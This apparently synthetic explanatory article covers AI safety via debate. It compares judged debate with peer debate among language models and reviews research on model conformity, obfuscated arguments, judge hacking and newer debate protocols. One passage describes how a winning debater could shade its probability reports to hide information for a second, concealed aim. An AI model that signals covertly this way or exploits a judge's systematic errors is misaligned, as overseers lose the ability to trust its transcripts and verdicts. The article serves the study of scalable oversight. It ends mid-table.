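# Model conformity and AI safety via debate: does the truthful side still win?

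## Debate before a judge and debate among peers

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* while at OpenAI. It relies on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a contest, so the debater with the true answer should tend to win.

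"Debate" now also refers to a second technique, in which several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, without a judge. In experiments, some models dropped correct answers when their peers disagreed, and others held on to wrong ones. How concerning these results are for the 2018 proposal depends on how similar the two kinds of debate are.

Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for methods by which a weaker supervisor, human or model, can reliably evaluate a more capable AI system. The need for such methods arises from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a language model's outputs and training pushes the model toward outputs they rate highly. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad. Once they cannot, the same training yields models that merely sound truthful, as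 Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions two other approaches: building the answer to a hard question out of answers to easier ones, and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Debate instead has a second, equally capable system look for flaws in the first system's answers. BlueDot's introduction, *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?*, compares the judge to a jury, whose members know little about forensics but can still reach a verdict after hearing the prosecution and the defence.

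### A judged debate, turn by turn

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. A human who saw only these answers would probably choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The debaters then take turns making short statements, and each can read everything said so far. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a length limit or one debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. The judge then reviews the question, both answers and the transcript, and names the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

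The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount. Training adjusts each debater to win more often, and a debater earns nothing for learning something along the way. Suppose Alice proposes Alaska, Bob answers with Bali, and Alice then says that on reflection Hawaii is better. She should lose even if Hawaii beats both, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues concede that this rule is unnatural compared with human discussion, where people learn from each other. But they care about the end point of training, where each debater already opens with its best argument. Debate is also mainly a training device, and once training is over, the system can simply state its answer.

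In experiments, researchers have to create the gap between debater and judge artificially. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did this by withholding information from the judge. Their debaters, all language models, could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. The judge had to answer a question about the story from three rounds of argument and short quotations that a tool checked against the text. Each debater also had a scratchpad that neither its opponent nor the judge could see.

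Michael and colleagues used a similar task with human debaters and specified the incentives exactly. After every round, the judge reports a probability for each answer and decides whether to continue. A debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on their own answer. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge continues. If the judge continues twice and ends at 80 per cent on the correct answer, the honest debater scores about −0.32, the dishonest debater −2.32 and the judge −0.42. The scores do not add up to a constant, so the game is not zero-sum, but the debaters' interests are still exactly opposed.

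Here, "honest" describes the debater defending the true answer and "dishonest" the debater defending the false one, regardless of what either believes.

### Sides, turns and the single consultant

In the original proposal, debaters choose what to argue for, and both may even argue for the same answer. Irving and colleagues count this as a safety feature because no debater is forced to lie. In their own experiments, however, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. Most later experiments also assign sides. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested an intermediate version called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given if asked directly and its opponent defends the other.

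A lying debater is harder to beat when it does not have to commit to one claim. Irving and colleagues ran a toy game in which two programs dispute which handwritten digit an image shows, by revealing pixels one at a time to a judge program that sees nothing else. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. It won 74.4 per cent when the liar could leave its claim open, so that any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2 against 59.7 per cent. The game involves no language, but it shows why the proposal treats a change of story as a defeat.

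Debaters can write simultaneously, having seen only earlier rounds, or take turns sequentially. In sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's latest argument before replying and so has the last word. Michael and colleagues mixed the two, with simultaneous openings and alternating turns after that. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between simultaneous and sequential turns.

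The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single model (or person) argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and half the time the experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater faces one persuasive expert and cannot independently tell whether that expert is lying. The setup is harsh, since a real assistant would presumably be right more than half the time. Still, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy. In an open version, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers.

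### The same question among peers

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) instead wanted to get better answers from existing models. Several copies of a model first answer the same question separately. Each copy then receives the others' responses, with a request to treat them as additional advice and produce an updated answer. Most of their experiments used three copies and two rounds.

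In an invented example, three such copies answer the vacation question, but this time no expedited passport service exists, so Alaska is the right answer. (Du and colleagues used arithmetic, school mathematics, chess and factual questions.) Two copies answer Bali, for the beaches. The third answers Alaska and mentions the passport. Each copy then reads the other two answers. The Bali copies may switch because the passport point settles the matter, which is a beneficial flip, a change from a wrong answer to a correct one. Or the Alaska copy may switch because it is outnumbered, even though neither of the others has answered its point about the passport, which is a harmful flip, from correct to wrong. The group ends up unanimous in both cases, so unanimity alone doesn't show whether an argument or a head count produced it.

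If the models still disagree after the last round, a majority vote can decide the answer. Du and colleagues relied mostly on the copies reaching agreement, which they almost always did. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran the same procedure on groups of stronger and weaker models in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* and made the vote the official last step.

These exchanges can be hard to interpret. In one transcript, Du and colleagues asked copies of a model for the number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and another gave the correct answer, 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy accepted the other's figure for the rubies but miscalculated the emeralds and arrived at 560. A round later, it said it agreed with the second copy and gave 595. Its final message contains no new calculation, so the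 model may have found its mistake or may have simply deferred.

Overall, debate helped. On arithmetic problems, a single copy scored 67.0 per cent, a majority vote without discussion 69.0 per cent, and debate 81.8 per cent. On school mathematics, the scores were 77, 81 and 85 per cent, and debate's gain over voting was within the margin of error. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so these scores are a poor guide to how current systems would perform. Two side observations are more relevant today. Du and colleagues found their models "agreeable" and suspected that instruction tuning or RLHF had made them so. They also found that prompts encouraging each copy to trust its own solution led to slower convergence and better final answers.

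| | Judged debate | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two debaters and a separate, weaker judge | Several models, alike or of mixed ability |
| Starting positions | Normally opposed, by assignment or choice | Whatever each model answers; they may coincide |
| Changing position | Counts as losing | Invited in every round |
| Who decides | The judge | The group, by convergence or majority vote |
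| Success for a participant | The judge picks its answer | None separate from the group's |
| Success for the method | The judge picks the true answer | The group's final answer is correct |
| Main purpose | A training signal for systems the judge cannot check alone | Better answers at the time of use |

The shared name has blurred the distinction between the two kinds of debate. Du and colleagues describe the 2018 procedure as among the work most similar to their own, though they note that it has humans assess the debate. More recent work separates the two more clearly. For example, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) treats oversight and answer generation as distinct purposes for debate.

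### Conformity and its neighbours

Conformity means changing an answer toward the answer of peers because they hold it. The idea comes from social psychology, and *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes its classic demonstration. Groups of male students compared the lengths of lines, answering aloud in turn. In each group, all but one were working with the experimenter, and they all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. People doing the task without this pressure erred less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 real subjects went along with the false majority in 36.8 per cent of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did.

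Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, after which extra opponents added little. A single truthful partner cut errors by three quarters. The effect held up when Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line experiment. They found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when money was at stake. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how social psychology presents its results, objects that textbooks emphasise conformity even though roughly 68 per cent of the critical responses were independent. That objection is fair, and the same caution applies to headlines about models.

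The majority in Asch's experiments gave no reasons, so anyone who changed their answer did so only because of what the others had said. Models in a peer debate usually send their reasoning along with their answers, so a change of answer may be conformity or ordinary persuasion. A model can also change its answer simply because someone asks again. Friendly wording is also a poor guide to conformity. Qian had small committees of models discuss opinion questions. Between 70.7 and 96.3 per cent of replies reported strong agreement under instructions to seek common ground, compared with between 9.5 and 19.3 per cent under hostile instructions. Yet members finished with the option they had started with in over 90 per cent of comparisons.

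Sycophancy is agreeing with another party, typically a user, at the expense of accuracy. It can occur with just one user. Stubbornness is the opposite failing, which is keeping a position, true or false, after someone has given a good argument against it. Keeping a correct answer despite a bad argument is not stubbornness, but counting changed answers cannot distinguish the two.

A concession, which occurs only in judged debate, is a debater's admission that its opponent is right, either altogether or on a point that decides the case. Alice's switch to Hawaii would be one. Unlike a flip in a peer debate, a concession makes the debater lose the game, and the judge treats it as evidence. A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right, which is called judge hacking. Model judges tend to favour longer arguments, for instance, so Khan and colleagues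 capped their length.

### From one kind of debate to the other

Most measurements of conformity in language models come from peer debate, where researchers can easily record each model's answer before and after it reads the others. The assumption that truth wins, however, concerns debate before a judge, where a debater faces one opponent instead of a majority, usually has to defend a side, and loses by giving way. These differences give reason to doubt that the peer results carry over. But judged debates use the same kind of model, often with the same training, and if that training made the models agreeable, a prompt that assigns them a side may not undo it. An honest debater can then concede a false point and lose a case it should have won.

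The judge further complicates the comparison because it is often a language model too, and it is the only participant in a judged debate that is free to change its position after every argument. We therefore need to find out both whether a debater that gives in to its peers also gives in to an opponent when doing so means losing, and whether the judge gives in to whichever side sounds more certain.

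## Why truthful arguments are supposed to win, and what that requires

In the view of Irving and colleagues, only experiments can settle whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting. Their case that lying is harder rests on an intuition about lying, a reward for each debater to find the other's mistakes, and an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

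### Why a lie should be hard to keep up

Suppose two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot, and each may reveal one pixel of it. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob claims it shows a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob replies that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it. Alice points out that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, where there is no green. Bob has to make each new lie fit a picture he did not choose, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Once Bob runs out of plausible replies, Alice reveals the pixel they disagree about and wins. Irving and colleagues built a website for this game and found in informal play that lying was extremely difficult, as long as the players knew how to play, but they did not run a formal experiment with people.

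The zero-sum reward gives Alice a reason to do this work, because she wins if Bob's answer is shown to be wrong. She also needs to refute only one of his claims, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose marks for leaving any opposing argument unanswered. If Bob is lying and needs ten claims to support his answer, Alice can win by refuting any one of them.

If lies are easier to refute than to tell, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues hope this describes every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. They also hope self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, will bring debaters close to such an equilibrium, much as it has produced very strong Go programs.

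### What an opponent adds

Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory by replacing the human judge with a computer program that can only do quick checks. On its own, the program can answer questions that are quick to solve. If another system gives it a proposed answer, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, like a very large sudoku. Complexity theorists call this class of problems NP. A forum post on image debates, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, places consultancy at this level because the judge can only verify the evidence the consultant brings.

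An opponent lets the judge settle whether an answer survives every possible rebuttal, which is a harder kind of question. A judge who hears only "Alaska" can't tell whether a better holiday exists. If a capable opponent tries to name one and fails, that is evidence that none does. Each further turn adds another objection or reply. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough turns and perfect debaters, a quick judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The number of turns must grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. PSPACE is believed to be far larger than NP and includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

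Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a short exchange can settle a huge computation. Alice states how many primes are in some range and how many are in each half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks out a half she miscounted. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of about a million numbers takes only 20 splits. The judge can catch a false total by checking some addition and testing one number, provided that Bob knows at every split which half is wrong.

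### Perfect players and actual models

The theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power who always make the best available move, so they never give up a position they could have won. A language model prompted to play Alice might give up such a position, and that would not contradict the theorem.

The digit game has the same limitation. Debate against a committed liar raised the judge program's accuracy far above the 59.4 per cent it reached on six randomly chosen pixels, or the 48.2 per cent on four. But the players were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. The result is decent evidence that honesty has an advantage when both sides play almost perfectly, but not evidence about models that their opponents can persuade, since search programs can't be persuaded.

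Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system will play optimally. They could only hope that debaters near the optimum would sometimes miss arguments without deliberately misleading the judge. They also described how training could go wrong. Once both debaters learn to be honest, they could forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any. If one of them then started lying again, it would win for a while.

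### Four things that have to go right

For truth to win a debate between actual models, four conditions must hold. Some debater has to defend the true answer, that debater must not yield, the debate has to expose the opponent's false claims, and the judge has to respond when it does.

Researchers can assign the true answer to a debater only when they already know it, and in real use nobody does. If Alice opens with a wrong answer, the reward gives Bob a reason to offer the right one, but he has to be able to find it, and two copies of the same model will probably share many mistakes. Debaters may also face questions that neither can answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it, so an honest "I don't know" need not count as a concession.

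The theory barely covers yielding to an opponent, since a perfect player with a winning reply always uses it. Conformity would do its damage here, because a model that drops a correct answer when its opponent disagrees loses the debate before anyone tests whether the lie was hard to defend. The theory does predict the opposite habit, defending a false claim to the end, at least in a debater that has already committed to one. Irving and colleagues considered a variant that treats each statement as the work of a separate agent, so that the agent speaking in round seven has no stake in a lie from round two. But the judge then has to evaluate individual statements mid-debate, which may be much harder than judging the whole debate.

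Exposing a false claim takes skill as well as persistence. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that their human judges got wrong and traced most of the errors to weak arguing by the debater with the correct answer, usually a poor choice of quotations. Vagueness can also make exposure harder. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that in debates between people, the dishonest side could make an ambiguous statement and later adopt whichever meaning suited it. Their remedy, cross-examination, is to save a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate went on, so a liar must either settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

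Exposing a flaw in an argument helps only if the judge recognizes it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest model judge had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. Human judges have weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points by rewriting one side's arguments with devices such as jargon and padding, whether or not that side was right.

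### What a concession costs

An invented example shows how much depends on the honest debater holding firm. All the numbers in it are assumptions and not measurements. Let h be the chance that the honest debater concedes and d the chance that the dishonest debater does. If neither concedes, the judge picks the true answer with probability q. If exactly one concedes, the judge rules against that debater with probability r. If both concede, the judge tosses a coin. The chance of a correct verdict is then

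accuracy = (1−h)(1−d)q + (1−h)dr + h(1−d)(1−r) + hd/2

The four terms cover, in order, the cases where neither debater concedes, only the dishonest debater concedes, only the honest debater concedes, and both concede. The results below use q = 0.75 and r = 0.9.

| Honest debater concedes (h) | Dishonest debater concedes (d) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
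| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

The last two rows contain the same total amount of conceding, but their accuracy differs by 20 percentage points. In general, swapping the two debaters' concession rates changes accuracy by the difference between the rates multiplied by (2r − 1). A concession by the honest debater cuts the judge's chance of being right from 75 to 10 per cent, while one by the dishonest debater raises it only from 75 to 90 per cent. If the dishonest debater never concedes, the judge does worse than a coin toss once h passes about 0.38.

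So an agreeable debater is not necessarily a problem. If both sides concede 30 per cent of the time, accuracy is still 0.62, and concessions help if they come mainly from the side that is wrong. We need to know how much more readily a model abandons true answers than false ones under attack, and an overall rate of changed answers doesn't distinguish the two.

Telling the judge to ignore concessions would not solve the problem. If the judge guesses whenever one side concedes (r = 0.5), accuracy rises from 0.57 to 0.67 in the third row but falls from 0.77 to 0.67 in the last. The right policy depends on which side concedes more often, which nobody can check in real use.

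The formula is crude because it treats the two debaters' concessions as independent of each other and of how hard the question is. In practice, an honest debater probably concedes most often when the false case is persuasive, and the judge might have got many of those debates wrong anyway. The damage would then be smaller than the table's figures. Training on the zero-sum reward should also lower both concession rates, but whether it lowers them evenly would have to be tested.

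### When nobody can find the flaw

If neither debater ever concedes, accuracy equals q, which depends on whether the honest debater can show the judge what is wrong with the lie. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that this is sometimes impossible even when both debaters know it is a lie. In debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

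Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite, though nobody has published its factors. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself, and cites a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no factors. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. This is the prime-counting game again, except that Bob doesn't know which half is wrong. He can truthfully say only that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about Bob's proof.

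Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could not tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. In their method for building an obfuscated argument, a debater chooses a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, a debater defending a false answer has a stock of false but plausible claims to build on. A judge can't identify such an argument by its length and complexity, because honest arguments can be long too. An expert who knows an answer through experience has to explain it in steps that a layperson can follow, and an error in any step might invalidate the argument.

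The problem matters for conformity because it makes the honest debater appear to be losing. When asked about any single step, an honest debater has to admit that the step is probably correct. An agreeable model could easily go on to concede the whole case, while a liar who keeps arguing is never refuted. A rule against conceding would prevent the concession but would not help the honest debater find the error.

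Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few of them. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048 and point to the false half of the argument. Barnes and Christiano are less sure how much obfuscation helps a liar in ordinary free-form debate, where the liar can use simpler tricks such as ambiguity and changing the subject.

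### Protocols that don't require finding it

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one reply in *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023). One debater, Alice, writes out her complete argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The other, Bob, objects to a step he believes is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Bob can work through the steps himself with about as much effort as Alice spent, so she can't hide an error from him.

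Human answers to the individual steps may be uncertain. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version of the protocol that handles this. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. If Bob thinks her figure is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts that one question to people repeatedly and compares the average with Alice's figure. The number of repetitions depends on a constant K, not on the length of the argument. If the probabilities at the individual steps change slightly, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K times as much. An argument whose conclusion depends on tiny differences in these probabilities has a large K and takes more repetitions to check.

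The method makes arguments long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that submits a large change to a piece of software. The system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. That gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, in which debaters focus on one small part of a huge argument.

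Their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, keeps the zooming in but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the RSA example, Bob could give each of the two claims a probability of 50 per cent. Alice's conclusion needs both to be true, so she has to challenge one of the figures, but she can't factor the number either and doesn't know which to choose. Bob wins if neither player can locate the flaw.

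Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins against any Bob if she can break her claim into solvable and stable parts. They also prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, for which he needs computing power comparable to hers. "Stable" means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't have large effects on the main claim. Without that condition, Bob could defeat a correct but delicate argument by slightly lowering the probability of every sub-claim. If the only efficient arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects the answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The definition of stability is easy to get wrong. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

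The guarantee for Bob has two weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so he may still lose on some of them. His winning strategy also depends on Alice's, because the proof constructs it by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice again breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a part to debate further.

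Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks a paper at random from those she counts as supporting the claim, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one she is wrong about (one sixth divided by two thirds). If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn her majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive.

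If the debate goes down several levels, Bob's overall chance of catching a lie is the product of his chances at each level. With three levels and a 1 in 4 chance at each, he catches a lie in at least 1 run out of 64, so about 300 runs give him a 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once. With 99 papers or sub-claims at every level, checking everything would mean looking at about 970,000 of them. Li and colleagues prove that following the protocol honestly is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do fundamentally better on these problems.

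In theory, these results answer much of the objection from obfuscated arguments. They assume that the argument has a certain structure instead of assuming that the honest debater can find the flaw, and it's unclear how many important questions have arguments with that structure. The results also still describe only which strategies are rewarded, and an estimator that raises its probabilities because the prover sounds confident is no longer following the strategy that the proof covers.

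### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

All of these protocols end by putting a small question to a person, or to a model that imitates one, and treating the typical answer as the truth. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, assumes that random errors in the answers should average out over training. Systematic errors are more serious because a debater can learn to rely on them. The outline therefore needs limits on how far people's answers depart from reality and how far the judge model departs from people, but it leaves open how low those limits have to be. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also calls for a procedure that stays safe under both kinds of error, and notes that asking people often enough deals with the random ones.

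The judge in the digit game already made systematic mistakes. Its errors were scattered fairly widely over the digits when it saw random pixels, but in the debates the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, with 5 especially easy to pass off as 8 and 4 as 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this happened because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest player could not point to a gap to prove that a digit was not an 8.

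According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata made the general version of this argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Suppose a judge gets 1 per cent of small questions wrong. If the errors are random, an honest debater loses about 1 debate in 100. But if the judge goes wrong on every question about, say, base rates, a dishonest debater who can steer each debate toward base rates may win nearly all of them. The judge's average accuracy, q in the arithmetic above, is the same in both cases. Voudouris and colleagues therefore want judges to be reliable on the worst questions that a debater could steer toward.

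They suggest juries as a possible remedy if the jurors are different enough. A majority vote cancels errors that jurors make independently but preserves an error that most of them share. Carro and colleagues found that adding judges to a panel of copies of one model did not help if most of them started with the same false belief. Juries could also bring conformity back into judged debate, since jurors who discuss the case before voting are themselves in a peer debate.

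### What a correct verdict leaves open

Holland and colleagues point out that even when the true answer wins and every claim the debater made was accurate, the debater still chose which true things to say, how to phrase them and in what order. It can use this freedom to pursue a second aim without risking its win. They model the debater as maximising its success at the task plus a weighted hidden objective, and look for strategies that score well on the hidden objective while keeping task success above a set level.

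Their example uses doubly-efficient debate. Alice has to report a probability at every step, and the judge rules against her only if a report is off by more than a certain tolerance. She can therefore shade each report slightly up or down, depending on some fact unrelated to the question, without changing her chance of winning. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Someone who knew what to look for could then read the fact off the transcript.

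This is a mathematical result about one protocol, so the gap exists even if nobody has seen a model do this. The failure also differs from conformity, because the honest debater here holds firm and wins. Holland and colleagues propose that the cross-examiner check for small deviations that persist over many rounds. The check leaves less room for this kind of signalling but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't guarantee that the transcript reveals nothing else.

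## How often models abandon correct answers under peer influence

Early experiments on whether models keep their correct answers in peer debate gave discouraging results. Wynn and colleagues formed groups of three from three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), let them discuss for two rounds, and compared the majority vote before and after. They tested all ten combinations on 100 questions each from CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives the accuracy of the vote, in per cent, for six of the groups.

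| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

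Across all ten groups, accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including every one on CommonSenseQA. Many of the changes are small relative to the standard errors, which are mostly between 1 and 4 points. Every drop of more than 3 points was in a group with at most one GPT-4o-mini. Wynn and colleagues stress that discussion can hurt even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, but when two copies of GPT-4o-mini were grouped with Mistral, accuracy fell by about 2 points on two datasets and 0.4 on the third. These losses could be noise.

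Agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right, and these harmful switches became more common in the second round. A correct agent was most likely to abandon its answer when neither of the other two agreed with it. Asch found a similar pattern in people, but the difficulty of the questions could explain part of it here. If only one of three models gets a question right, the question is probably hard, and that model may have been guessing.

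Wynn and colleagues suspected that training models to please users had also made them too agreeable toward other models. To test this, they told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximize the total. Harmful flips, from correct answers to wrong ones, did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. A model that thinks its peers are probably right will also switch to maximize its payoff, so this result doesn't show that the models preferred agreement to accuracy. The payoff was also only a promise in the prompt, which is much weaker than the training reward that the debate proposal relies on.

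### Changes that happen without any peers

Some of these models might have changed their answers just because they were asked again, and Wynn and colleagues had no control condition for that. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added one in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had complete records. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question.

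Each copy then answered again in three parallel calls, each starting from its original answer, so no call could affect another. In one call, it was only asked to reconsider. In another, it also saw the other four copies' answers. In the third, it saw their reasoning as well. Hao and colleagues sorted the cases by the least peer information a copy had seen when it changed its answer.

| What the copy did | Cases | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to wrong |
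|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held firm alone, then adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held firm both times, then adopted a peer's answer on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Changed in some other pattern | 143 | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |

In 37 per cent of cases, the copy changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 (29.3 per cent) of the 3,277 cases where the answer stayed the same, the copy adopted a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers. Hao and colleagues call only these 960 cases "strict conformity". Without this control, they would have counted far more, because copies changed their answers in 2,436 cases after seeing their peers' answers. In 1,342 of those, the same copy had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though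 not always to the same one.

The 37 per cent applies only to questions the model was unsure about, since copies of it had already disagreed on them. The figure also depends on the wording of the request. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8 per cent of answers, while a request to reconsider changed 16.7 per cent. Other models behaved very differently. On MMLU-Pro, reconsidering without seeing peers' answers changed 11.9 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74.1 per cent of Qwen3-Plus's. Qwen3-Plus changed its answers less often (47.8 per cent) when it could see its peers' answers. One retry without peers can't identify every unstable answer, so chance probably also accounts for some of the 960 cases.

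### Which way the flips go

Among the 960 cases, beneficial flips outnumbered harmful ones by 349 to 295, but those totals depend on how many copies could have flipped in each direction. Of the 3,277 stable copies, 1,466 began with a correct answer, and about 20 per cent of those switched to a peer's wrong answer. The other 1,811 began with a wrong answer. Only 920 of them had a correct peer, and about 38 per cent of those 920 adopted the correct answer.

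That comparison isn't quite fair, because copies with correct answers usually had more allies, and allies make a copy more likely to keep its answer, right or wrong. Hao and colleagues therefore recalculated both rates as if the two groups had the same distribution of allies. Harmful adoption was then 24.4 per cent and beneficial adoption 33.1 per cent, a gap of 8.75 percentage points in favour of the truth (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 13.4). When copies could also see their peers' reasoning, both rates were higher and the gap was about the same, at 8.33 points.

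The averages hide an important exception. The next table shows how often (in per cent) a stable copy gave up a correct answer or corrected a wrong one, by the number of peers who shared its original answer.

| Peers who agree | Harmful, answers only | Beneficial, answers only | Harmful, with reasoning | Beneficial, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
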